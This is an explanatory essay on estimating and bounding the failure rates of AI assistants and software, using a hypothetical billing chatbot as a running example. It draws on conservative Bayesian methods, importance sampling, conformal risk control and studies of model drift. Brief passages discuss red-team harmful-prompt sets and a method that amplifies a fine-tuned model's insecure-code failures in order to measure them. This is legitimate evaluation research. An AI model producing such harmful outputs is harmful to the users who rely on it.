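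Many published tests of AI systems are too small to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same formulas to eight sets of harmful prompts. A model that responds harmfully to one such prompt in 1,000 would have a 73 per cent chance of passing all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT. The largest set has 2,100 prompts, so passing all of them gives an upper bound of 0.14 per cent on the rate of harmful responses. Because the prompts are hostile, that bound does not apply to accidents in ordinary use.

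### The chance of a failure in future use

A manager would usually rather know the chance that something goes wrong next month. Bayesian statistics can supply it, at the price of a prior, which is a probability distribution that expresses what the assessor believed about p before the test. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean tests, Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of a clean test, and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1. This gives the density (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging (1 − p)ᵐ over that density gives the probability that the next m demands also succeed:

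(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

With m = n this is just over one half, so after 3,000 clean conversations there is about an even chance of at least one serious failure in the next 3,000. The chance of getting through a month of 500,000 conversations without a serious failure is 0.6 per cent.

The uniform prior also gives a 95 per cent probability that p is below 0.1 per cent, so here the Bayesian and classical answers agree almost exactly. But the uniform prior is a strange description of anyone's beliefs, because it gives even odds, before the test, that the assistant fails in more than half of its conversations. A developer with good reasons to expect fewer failures could use a more favourable prior, and the answer would then depend partly on how good those reasons were.

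### Why testing alone cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) did this calculation for systems that run continuously in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If the prior treats all failure rates alike, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. An even chance of surviving another billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing without failure, or about 114,000 years.

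They also worked out how favourable a prior would have to be to make a short test sufficient. In their example, a 1,000-hour test must establish that a program has an even chance of surviving a million hours. One prior that leads to this conclusion already gives the program a 46 per cent chance before the test starts, so the test adds almost nothing and the assessor in effect has to believe the claim already. The other priors they tried were no better.

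Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion without priors. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in ten billion hours. One copy would need over a million years to run for that long, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would need 114 years. They also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as engineers repair faults. They fitted such a model to data from six programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. The faults that cause frequent failures turn up early, and each later one takes longer to find, while removing it improves the system less.

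Even with a good track record, a developer's next system is far from certain to be reliable enough. If the developer's method has produced a sufficiently reliable system n times out of n, and the assessor starts with a uniform prior on the method's success rate, Littlewood and Strigini calculate a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next system will also be sufficiently reliable. For ten successes out of ten, that probability is 92 per cent.

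Systems that rarely receive inputs and that engineers can test quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 16 days. They thought few real-time systems would qualify. A chatbot is closer to this case than a flight-control computer is, because its developer can run thousands of test conversations at once.

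Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument after twenty years and considered its basic message still valid. They wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but that the main doubts are then about whether the simulation and the judge can be trusted. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and on what evidence engineers can collect about it. If they rewrote the paper, they would give more weight to how confident an assessor can be in a claim, including the claim that the software has no faults.

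### Conservative Bayesian inference

The assessors of the Sizewell B reactor had only partial confidence in its shutdown software. The original requirement was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, and experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall that some of the reasoning seemed to be that assessors who were reasonably confident of one in 10,000 could claim only one in 1,000 and treat that figure as true. Bishop and colleagues developed what engineers now call conservative Bayesian inference to find out whether such reasoning can be justified.

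The assessor needs to state only one belief, such as 99 per cent confidence that p is at most 0.0005, rather than a whole prior. Many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

Before any testing, the worst prior puts 99 per cent of the probability at p = 0.0005, the highest value allowed, and the remaining 1 per cent at p = 1, a system that always fails. The probability that the next demand fails is then 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01, or about 0.0105. Almost all of this comes from the 1 per cent of doubt. To support a failure probability of one in 1,000, an expert would need 99.91 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000, which few could honestly claim.

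Now suppose that the system passes n tests. A system that always fails could not have done so, so the worst prior has to move the 1 per cent of doubt to some smaller value z. If z is large, the clean test makes it very improbable. If z is small, it does little harm. The method chooses the z that maximises the probability of failure on the next demand,

[0.99 · y(1 − y)ⁿ + 0.01 · z(1 − z)ⁿ] / [0.99 · (1 − y)ⁿ + 0.01 · (1 − z)ⁿ],

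where y = 0.0005. After 50 clean tests, the worst z is about 0.02 and the result is 0.000573. After the billing assistant's 3,000, it is 0.000501, or about 250 serious failures a month.

Only 50 tests removed most of the effect of the doubt. However, no number of clean tests can take the result below 0.0005, because the worst prior allows no smaller value of p. If the assessor had started with 90 per cent confidence in a failure rate of one in 10,000, the same 3,000 conversations would have given 0.000113, or fewer than 60 failures a month, but nearly all of that improvement would have come from the assessor's opinion.

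With weak beliefs, the method needs many more tests than it would with an ordinary prior. Salako and Muhammad consider three claims about future demands, each of which requires 4,602 failure-free tests under a uniform prior. When they keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of p, and assume the worst within each range, the requirement rises to between about 39,000 and 52,000 tests. The worst prior also changes with the question, so an assessor can't raise the conservative probability of surviving one demand to a power to get the probability of a month without failure.

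### A probability that there is no fault

The lower limit disappears if the assessor can justify some probability that p is exactly zero, meaning that the system has no fault that its intended use could ever trigger. Suppose this probability is 50 per cent and the assessor states no other belief. The worst prior then puts the other 50 per cent on the single value of p that makes failure on the next conversation most likely. After 3,000 clean conversations, the probability of that failure is at most 0.000093, and this bound keeps falling in inverse proportion to the number of clean conversations. If the probability of no fault is only 10 per cent, the bound is 0.00037, close to the 0.00033 that a uniform prior gives.

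The difference is much greater over long periods. With a 50 per cent prior probability of no fault, the billing assistant would have at least a 51 per cent chance of getting through its next 500,000 conversations without a serious failure, compared with 0.6 per cent under the uniform prior. Again, almost all of that chance comes from what the assessor believed before the test. A single failure would prove that there is a fault, and Salako and Muhammad show that the conservative chance of future success would then drop to zero unless the assessor had stated further beliefs about small values of p.

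One objection is that such beliefs are hard to justify. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that experts find it difficult to give even one or two points of a prior and are very poor at judging extreme probabilities. They think an expert could more comfortably argue that a simple, formally verified system may be entirely correct than that a complex system must have faults but will almost never fail. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-Based Systems*, likewise regards perfection as possible only for sufficiently simple software, and even then never certain. Possible evidence for perfection includes failure-free tests, the record of the development process and formal proofs.

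A language model that answers the public is not simple in this sense. Nobody has a convincing argument that the billing assistant will never give seriously wrong guidance, so a reasonable probability that it has no fault would be close to zero. An assessor might reasonably give a substantial probability of having no relevant fault to the short piece of conventional code that prevents the assistant from changing customers' accounts. The assessor could then make a much stronger claim about unauthorised changes than about wrong answers.

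### Importance sampling for rare failures

A test with no failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate but no useful estimate of it. The Clopper-Pearson lower bound is then zero, a weakness that *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out for rare harmful outputs. If two versions of an assistant both pass 3,000 tests, the developer can't tell from these results which one fails less often.

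Importance sampling deals with this by making failures commoner in the test and then correcting for it. The tester draws demands from a distribution Q, chosen to produce more failures, instead of from the operational profile P. Each failure then counts in proportion to how much more or less often its demand would have come up in real use:

estimated p = (1/n) Σ F(x) · P(x)/Q(x).

Suppose again that the assistant mishandles every bill that spans a tariff change, and that one conversation in 5,000 concerns such a bill. An ordinary test of 1,000 conversations has only an 18 per cent chance of including one. If 500 of the 1,000 conversations are about such bills instead, the assistant fails all 500. Each failure has a weight of 0.0002/0.5 = 0.0004, so the estimated failure rate is 500 × 0.0004/1,000 = 0.0002, which matches the true rate of one in 5,000.

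The weights can also make the result unstable. A single failure among the other 500 conversations would have a weight of about 2 and add 0.002 to the estimate, ten times as much as the 500 tariff failures together. To use the method, testers need to know how common each kind of demand is in use. Q also has to include every kind of failure that P can produce, because weighting cannot correct for a kind of failure that the test leaves out.

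With language models, testers can apply the same idea to the random choice of words. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) tested it in October 2026 on Qwen3-8B, a small open model they had trained further to write secure code. In one task, the model has to write code that compares two secret passwords and always takes the same time. It fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can reveal something about the secret.

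The method compares the model before and after the extra training to measure how the training changed the probability of each next piece of text. It then reverses that change and continues in the same direction, past the original model, until failures are common. A scan of outputs, which nobody has to judge, helps to choose how far to go. An automatic judge then checks 1,024 outputs at the chosen setting. In one illustrative run of the password task, 124 of them were failures.

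Reichherzer and colleagues use these failures to estimate the failure rates of the unaltered models in two ways. In their main method, they assume that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly as the push weakens, and calculate the slope from the probabilities of the failed outputs. The other method is importance sampling, which weights each failure by its probability under the unaltered model divided by its probability under the altered one.

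To check the results, they counted failures directly, which took up to hundreds of thousands of outputs for the rarest ones. The 41 failure rates they checked went as low as a few in 100,000, and the straight-line estimate was within a factor of three for 37 of them. On short expressions, where failures take a single form, importance sampling did about as well as the straight-line estimate. Choosing the setting differently made importance sampling the most accurate method, with a typical error of 19 per cent, but required about four times as many judged outputs.

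Importance sampling sometimes gave very inaccurate estimates for longer pieces of code, which can fail in several ways. On one task, none of the failing programs from the direct count appeared among the altered model's failures. The importance-sampling estimate was 77 times too low, and its 95% interval covered only values about 50 to 120 times too low. The interval could not account for failures that the altered model never produced. The straight-line estimate of the same failure rate was only 31% too high. For the same task and the model at an earlier stage of its extra training, however, the straight-line estimate was five times too high, and in one case on a different task it was about eight times too low.

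A tester can detect this problem only by making the direct count that the method is meant to replace. The study also covers only one small model and short pieces of code. The method requires the word probabilities of both versions of the model. Each estimate is for a fixed prompt, so for the billing assistant it would give the chance of failure in one particular conversation. The company would still need the operational profile to combine these estimates into p.

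## Whether the test inputs resemble the inputs in use

The sum that defines p runs over every possible demand, and nobody can estimate a frequency for each one. Testers therefore group demands into types. If type i makes up a share wᵢ of real use, and the system fails on it with probability qᵢ, then

p = Σ wᵢ · qᵢ.

Testing gives evidence about the qᵢ, while the wᵢ come from the operational profile. A tester who counts failures over the whole test is using the shares in the test as the wᵢ, whether or not they match real use.

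The billing assistant had no serious failures in its 3,000 test conversations. Suppose that 150 of them were disputes, but that disputes make up 30 per cent of real use. The 150 disputes give an upper bound of 1.98 per cent on the probability of a serious failure in a dispute, and the other 2,850 conversations give a bound of 0.105 per cent for everything else. Weighted by real use, the bound is 0.3 × 1.98 + 0.7 × 0.105, or about 0.7 per cent, compared with the 0.1 per cent the company had been claiming. At 500,000 conversations a month, the limit on expected failures rises from 500 to about 3,300.

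This figure needs a small correction because each of the two bounds has a 5 per cent chance of being too low, so the company can be only 90 per cent confident in both at once. Using 97.5 per cent confidence for each bound restores 95 per cent overall and raises the figure to 0.8 per cent.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, avoid the correction by treating all the types together. With nᵢ tests of type i, the chance of a clean test is about e^(−Σ nᵢqᵢ). At 95% confidence, the result rules out any combination of failure probabilities for which Σ nᵢqᵢ is more than 3. In the worst case, all of that allowance falls on the type with the fewest tests relative to its share of use, so

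p ≤ 3 · max(wᵢ/nᵢ).

For the disputes this gives 3 × 0.3/150, or 0.6 per cent. The bound is six times the original because disputes are six times as common in use as in the test. The 3,000 conversations therefore give the same bound as a test of only 500 with the same proportion of disputes as in use, which would be 150 disputes and 350 others.

The bound can rise much more when the type that becomes more common was rare in the tests. Bishop and Povyakalo's example also has 3,000 clean tests, of which only six belong to the rarest of five types. If that type makes up 10.2 per cent of use instead of 0.2 per cent, the bound rises from 0.1 to 4 per cent. An earlier formula by Ehrenberger gives 0.2 per cent in the same case, which is far too low. Another 300 clean tests of the rare type would bring the bound down to 0.22 per cent. The billing company could restore its bound of 0.1 per cent with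 750 more clean tests on disputes. If it knew only that no type exceeds 30 per cent of use, it would need about 900 clean tests of each type, or 9,000 in total for ten types.

### Two limits that need no types

Weighting by type works only if the disputes in the test resemble the disputes in use. If the logged disputes mostly concern small sums and those in use are more complicated, the failure probability within the type changes too. Two general limits avoid this problem by comparing the distributions of individual inputs.

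One limit uses the ratio between the two distributions. If no input is more than M times as common in use as in the test, then no term in the sum for p can be more than M times as large, and

p(use) ≤ M · p(test).

This holds for any pattern of failures. In the dispute example, M is 6, provided that the conversations within each type have the same distribution in the test as in use. If even one kind of conversation can occur in use but had no chance of occurring in the test, M is infinite, however rare that kind is. A company also can't measure M directly for free text, because almost every conversation is unique. In practice, it has to estimate M from types of conversation and argue that each type is much the same in the test as in use.

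The other limit uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of inputs. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) proves the general version, for any loss with a fixed minimum and maximum. For failures, which count as 0 or 1, it becomes

|p(use) − p(test)| ≤ total variation distance.

This limit always exists, even when some inputs are entirely new, but it is very loose for rare failures. In the dispute example the distance is 25 per cent, so the limit on the failure rate is 25.1 per cent, whereas the ratio gives a limit of 0.6 per cent.

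Even a small amount of new traffic makes this limit useless. Suppose the company starts selling phone insurance, which never came up in the test, and 1 per cent of conversations are now about it. The distance between the test and use distributions is then at least 1 per cent, and the limit on the failure rate is at least 1.1 per cent, or 5,500 failures a month. More tests on the old topics cannot bring the limit below 1 per cent, because the assistant might give seriously wrong guidance in every conversation about insurance. To support a claimed failure rate of 0.1 per cent, the company would need to know that the two distributions differ by less than 0.1 per cent.

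*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997) likewise says that errors in the profile that hardly affect confidence in a failure rate of one in 1,000 would seriously undermine a claim of one in a million.

If the company notices the new topic, it can fix the problem with little extra testing. By Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, 30 clean conversations about insurance would bring the bound back to 0.1 per cent, because 30 is 1 per cent of 3,000. A new kind of conversation that nobody has noticed is a more serious danger.

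### Estimating the task mix

Engineers who test reactor protection software start from a list of plant incidents that should shut the reactor down, and test each kind in proportion to its expected frequency. For software that people use directly, Littlewood and Strigini warn that forecasts of use made before launch are often wrong, because people find unforeseen uses for the software. Adding a feature can also change how often people use the old ones. A company whose assistant is already in service can sample its real traffic, although the mix of requests may change afterwards.

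To resemble the inputs in use, test inputs must reflect how often features occur together, as well as how often each occurs. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a program that handles hospital patients, of whom 45 per cent are male and 10 per cent are pregnant. A test generator that treats the two facts as independent will make 4.5 per cent of its patients pregnant men. They also caution that a profile of the average user may not describe any actual user, so individual users may experience failure rates quite different from the one the tester calculates.

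*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* presents HIP-LLM, a statistical method that accounts for the mix of tasks in use. The method divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. It assumes that success rates in the same domain come from a common distribution, so when a subdomain has few tests, results from the domain's other subdomains help estimate its success rate. It treats different domains as unrelated. The assessor gives ranges instead of exact values for the parameters of the prior, so the result is a range of probability distributions. HIP-LLM then averages the subdomain results to get a result for each domain, and averages the domain results to get one for the whole model, weighting each subdomain and domain by its share of use.

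The experiments show how much these weights can matter. GPT-4o answered 90.9 per cent of questions correctly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but only 55.2 per cent on RACE-H, a set of multiple-choice reading questions for high-school students. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90 per cent on BoolQ and 84 per cent on RACE-H. The table gives the weighted averages of these scores for the three task mixes in the study.

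| Share of RACE-H questions in use | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 87 per cent correct | 89 per cent correct |
| 52 per cent | 72 per cent correct | 87 per cent correct |
| 90 per cent | 59 per cent correct | 85 per cent correct |

When few of the questions come from RACE-H, the two models look almost equally reliable, but when many do, GPT-4o fails nearly three times as often as the other model. HIP-LLM gives a range for each figure, and GPT-4o's three ranges were well separated. These mixes of questions were illustrations, and nobody measured them in real use.

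HIP-LLM's treatment of uncertain profiles is less developed. The weights can in principle be probability distributions, but the experiments use fixed values, and the paper calls this part simplified. Its simulation also does not show much benefit from having the right profile. The true reliability was 58.6 per cent, and with the larger samples HIP-LLM's estimates were slightly closer to it with weights based on dataset sizes than with the correct weights. The errors were all about one percentage point or less, so the simulated mismatch was probably too mild to show how much a wrong profile can distort the estimate.

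Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, extend the method by using a usage log to estimate an interval for each demand type's share of use. If m of the M logged demands belong to a type, the interval for its share runs from m/(M + s) to (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight given to prior opinion. With s = 2 and six disputes among 20 logged conversations, the share of disputes lies between 27 and 36 per cent. This interval accounts only for the choice of prior. An ordinary 95% confidence interval, which accounts for sampling variation, would run from about 12 to 54 per cent, so a company that relied on the narrower interval could still be badly wrong about its mix of demands.

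In Tunctürk and colleagues' own case study, three models read hazard statements from web pages about chemicals and voted on the result. The researchers assumed, without using a log, that 20 per cent of demands would be substances with a single hazard statement. When they allowed any share from 5 to 35 per cent, the range for the system's failure probability widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Uncertainty about the models still contributed more to the range than uncertainty about use.

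### Different wordings of the same request

A profile usually lists requests coarsely, such as "asks why the bill went up", but customers can write that request in thousands of ways. Unlike a calculator that ignores spaces, a language model may treat "17+25" and "17 + 25" differently. Zhao cites a study by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning changed the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points.

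Zhao therefore splits the operational profile in two. P(d) is the probability of a request d, and K(x | d) is the probability that a customer who makes this request will type the text x. The failure probability becomes

p = Σ P(d) · Σ K(x | d) · F(x),

where the inner sum runs over all the ways of making the request. Suppose that 80 per cent of customers who ask about a higher bill write clearly and 20 per cent write in a hurry, with misspellings, and that the assistant fails on 0.05 per cent of the clear messages and 2 per cent of the hurried ones. The true failure probability for this request is 0.44 per cent. A tester who writes one clear version of the question and runs it many times will measure 0.05 per cent.

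Generating paraphrases is not enough to make the wording of test inputs match real use. Each variant has to keep the meaning and the set of acceptable answers, and the tester has to know how often customers write that way. Sclar's figure shows that format can matter a great deal, but it doesn't measure how many real users meet a bad format. If the company draws its test conversations at random from real traffic and leaves them unedited, the sample already includes the variation in wording, and Zhao warns against counting it a second time. The mismatch arises when someone tidies the logs or writes the test questions from scratch.

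### Testing the model without its users

Even unaltered logs can be misleading when a task takes several turns, because a customer's second message responds to whatever the previous system or employee said. A different answer from the new assistant might have led to a different message. A trial of medical advice shows that real users can have a large effect on the results.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in the UK for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a study led from the University of Oxford. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control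 group that could use whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants and named relevant conditions significantly more often. If a failure means naming no relevant condition, the failure rate was about 5 per cent for the models alone and more than 65 per cent for people using them.

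The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, partly, it seems, because users had left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Users also often failed to pick out the right suggestion from those the model had offered. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

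The tests on the models alone sampled complete, well-written cases when they should have sampled consultations with members of the public, because that was the service being considered. Reweighting the ten scenarios could not have corrected this, because the test contained no partial descriptions. Replacing the participants with a language model that played the patient did not work either. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, and their scores on the different scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

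The trial is limited as evidence about current systems because it ran from August to October 2024, newer models are much stronger, and the participants were acting out an illness rather than suffering from one. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether better models would narrow the gap. People could also disagree about whether an assistant has failed when it names the right condition and the user ignores it. A company has to settle that in its definition of a failure, but it can only find out how often users ignore a correct answer by testing with real users.

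### Conformal risk control

Machine-learning researchers have developed methods whose guarantees need no assumptions about how a model works or what its inputs look like. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced one that adjusts a system until its expected loss is below a chosen limit.

Suppose the billing assistant gives each answer a confidence score and hands the case to a human when the score is below a threshold. Raising the threshold means more handovers, and can only reduce the number of serious failures by the assistant. The company tries different thresholds on n conversations that a judge has already labelled, and picks the lowest one for which

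(number of failures + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the failure probability that the company will accept. With 3,000 conversations and α at 0.1 per cent, the threshold may let through at most two failures. The method then guarantees that the probability of a serious failure in the next conversation is at most 0.1 per cent.

The proof assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the conversations is equally likely. The next conversation is then equally likely to be any of the 3,001, so its expected loss equals the average loss over all of them. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the next conversation being a failure. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the argument into two steps. First, a higher threshold never causes more failures, so the chosen threshold is at least as strict as the one the company would have picked using all 3,001 conversations.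 Second, this stability keeps the expected loss under the limit.

The guarantee is weaker than a 95% upper bound in one respect. It holds on average over all the test samples the company might have drawn, so a particular sample may lead to a threshold that lets through too many failures. If the threshold were fixed in advance, two failures in 3,000 conversations would give a 95% upper bound of 0.21 per cent, about twice the conformal figure.

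Assuming exchangeability also amounts to assuming that the sample is representative. Independent draws from one operational profile are exchangeable, but conversations from a test with 5 per cent disputes are not exchangeable with those from later use with 30 per cent. Suppose the two failures that the threshold let through were both among the 150 disputes. If the assistant keeps failing on disputes at that rate, and they make up 30 per cent of use, it will fail in 0.4 per cent of all conversations, four times the limit. The method's guarantee applies only to the average failure rate over the mix of conversations in the test, not to the rate on disputes.

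*Conformal Risk Control* also limits how much the failure rate can rise when the data change. The limit is α plus the total variation distance between each test example and the new one, summed over all the examples. If the distance is 1 per cent for each of 3,000 conversations, the sum is 30, which is useless as a limit because a probability cannot exceed 1. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* improves on this by giving each example a weight, chosen without looking at the data, so that examples likely to resemble the new conversation can count for more. But if every example is still 1 per cent away from current use, the failure rate may be a percentage point higher than α. A company can do better by reweighting the conversations as in importance sampling, but that again requires the operational profile.

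## Changes in the model, its users and its surroundings over time

Even if the 3,000 test conversations match real use perfectly, they do so only for the period they came from. To apply the result to later months, the company has to assume stationarity, meaning that nothing relevant changes. Zhao points out that changes to the service, the operational profile and the judge each weaken a different part of the claim. In the sum p = Σ P(x) · F(x), a change to the service alters F and a change in use alters P. A new judge alters neither, but it changes the failure rate the company measures.

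| What changes | Example | What it invalidates | What the company can still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The provider replaces the model | F, possibly for every demand | The operational profile and the judge |
| Standing instructions, filters or tools | A new instruction to keep answers short | F, possibly for every demand | The operational profile and the judge |
| Retrieved documents | A revised refund policy | F for demands that use the document | Results on unrelated topics |
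| Users' habits | More customers bring disputes | P | Results for each type of demand, reweighted |
| The outside world | A new tariff | P and F | Results on unaffected topics |
| The judge | A stricter severity scale | The measured rate | The stored conversations, scored again |

A system can start to fail because the world around it changes, even if the system itself stays the same. For example, if a tariff rises on 1 July and an assistant keeps quoting the old price, that answer becomes a serious failure, even though it was correct in June.

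### Users who trust the system more

Some changes in use result from the system's own success. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2000 that office software often changes how people work, so its conditions of use are not stable. Customers who get good answers to simple billing questions may start asking the assistant about cases they would once have taken to a human.

Suppose the assistant fails on 0.01 per cent of simple questions and 1 per cent of hard ones, and 5 per cent of questions are hard. It has about 300 serious failures a month. If the share of hard questions rises to 20 per cent as customers trust it more, the same assistant has about 1,040. A new version that halved both failure probabilities would still have 520, so the company could improve its assistant on every kind of question and still see more failures. Customers who trust the assistant may also check its answers less,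 in which case each failure does more harm.

The failure rate can also fall even though the assistant has not improved. After a well-publicised mistake, for example, customers may take their hard cases elsewhere.

### Drift in deployed language models

A company that rents a model from a provider may not know when F changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine providers disclose. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten releases in 19 months. Fewer than half of the nine document changes in how existing models behave, and none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model now in use is the one tested in the published safety evaluation. Some providers let customers request a fixed, dated version, but customers still cannot check whether the filters and other software around the model have changed.

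Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large differences between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports a more extreme case from 2025, in tests of chatbots in long conversations. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. In October the ratio was roughly reversed, while ChatGPT-4o had hardly changed. The August figures came from the benchmark's original run, so differences between the two tests may explain part of the reversal.

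Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran a more controlled comparison, in which language models decided how much to invest in a startup whose founder's name and university varied. Facchini sent the same 5,400 requests to the same dated version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again a year later. The overall pattern of bias had changed (p = 0.005), while a repeat five weeks after the second test found no detectable change. The premium for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. However, no single effect passed the strictest statistical test, and Facchini could not confirm from the 2025 records which model had replied. Facchini could not repeat the audit for the other three models from 2025, because their providers had retired two and the third was no longer available by the same route.

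These studies show that an unchanged model name is poor evidence that a model's behaviour has stayed the same. They measured common behaviours, so they do not show how much a failure rate of one in 10,000 might change.

### What an old version's record is worth

When a model changes, the strictest policy is to discard all evidence about the old one. Littlewood and Strigini describe this as the rule in the British nuclear industry, where any changed program is treated as a new one whose reliability must be shown from scratch. Showing with 99 per cent confidence that it fails on at most one demand in 1,000 then takes about 4,600 demands without a failure after every change. Under IEC 61508, too, past use counts as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions.

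Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, say this can reasonably be called too harsh. Small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do, so the old record is still relevant, "but a little less so". It is difficult to work out how much less relevant it is.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, start from a single belief, which is that the new system is no worse than the old one, held with confidence c. They apply conservative Bayesian inference to this belief. If the assessor knows that the old system's failure probability is p₀, the worst expected failure probability for the new one, before any tests, is

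1 − c(1 − p₀).

Suppose long experience has shown that the old billing assistant fails once in 10,000 conversations, and the company is 90 per cent confident that the new version is no worse. The formula gives a worst-case failure rate of just over 10 per cent, or about 50,000 failures a month, because in the worst case the new version, if it is worse than the old one, fails every time. Even a short test without a failure rules that out. The table gives the figures after 3,000 failure-free conversations with the new version.

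| Starting belief | Expected failure probability | Failures expected per month |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent confidence that it is no worse | 0.000113 | 57 |
| 50 per cent confidence that it is no worse | 0.000193 | 96 |
| Old record discarded, uniform prior | 0.000333 | 167 |

Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50 per cent as a cautious probability that a bug fix leaves a program no worse, since programmers are more likely to improve a program than to make it worse. This argument cannot support an estimate below the old version's failure rate, however many tests the new version passes without failure, because a version that is "no worse" may be only as good as the old one.

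An assessor who has a full probability distribution for the old system's failure rate can get below that limit, but may need more tests than someone starting afresh. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the old system's expected failure probability is about one in 1,000. If the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the new system is no worse, 100,000 failure-free demands support an expected failure probability of 0.000114 for the new system. The classical method needs only 40,394 to support the same figure at 99 per cent confidence. The old record does save tests when the claim is weaker. In that case, 10,000 failure-free demands support 0.000237, for which the classical method needs about 19,400. The old record stops saving tests for stricter claims because the 10 per cent of doubt keeps the figure above about 0.000086, however many failure-free demands follow. If the assessor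 is certain that the new system is no worse, 100,000 failure-free demands support 0.0000263, for which the classical method needs about 175,000. These comparisons are loose, because the classical figures are confidence bounds and the others are expected values.

Littlewood and colleagues prove that, even when an assessor is sure the new system is no worse than the old one, using the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one is optimistic, though it may seem cautious. In the last example, it would give about 0.000009 after 100,000 clean demands, a third of the conservative figure. The new system might be better than the old one only if the old one was very bad. It would then have a moderate failure rate, which takes many clean tests to rule out.

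The same mathematics applies when an unchanged system moves to a new environment that engineers believe is no more demanding. Engineers wrongly believed this when they reused the inertial platform of the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5. Salako and colleagues also found that more evidence from the old setting does not always help. In their example of a driverless car that moves to a second city, a longer clean record in the first city can at first reduce the number of miles needed in the second. Beyond a certain point that number rises again, because the assessor has stated nothing that rules out a car that is excellent in one city and poor in the other.

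Confidence that a new version is no less reliable than the old one should depend on how often similar changes have reduced reliability before. For language models, a better average score is weak evidence of this, because the new version can fail in different ways. In Facchini's audit, the older DeepSeek model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders and gave them about €30,000 more when it funded them. Its successor cut the difference in amounts to about €9,000, but the gap in funding rates grew to 33 percentage points. A company that checked only the amounts would have concluded that most of the bias was gone.

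### Reliability growth

To fit a reliability growth model, the tester records how long the program runs between failures, repairs the fault after each one, and fits a curve to the gaps. If the billing assistant's first three gaps were 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 conversations, a simple doubling trend would make the next gap 8,000.

Littlewood and Strigini consider these models among the most successful techniques available when the data are good. But the models only extend a trend, so they cannot predict that a repair will fail or introduce a new fault. According to the Shape of Code blog post *good enough*, there is also too little data to show that any of the many proposed models predicts consistently better than the others.

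The assumption that repairs make a system more reliable is harder to defend for a language model than for a conventional program. A repair to a program usually changes a small piece of code, but retraining a model or rewriting its standing instructions can change its answers on any subject.

### How long a doubled failure rate goes unnoticed

The company could instead monitor the assistant in use. Suppose again that it fails seriously once in 10,000 conversations, or about 50 times a month. Staff review a random 1 per cent of conversations, which is 5,000 a month. At two minutes each, that is roughly a full-time job for one person, who will find one failure every two months on average.

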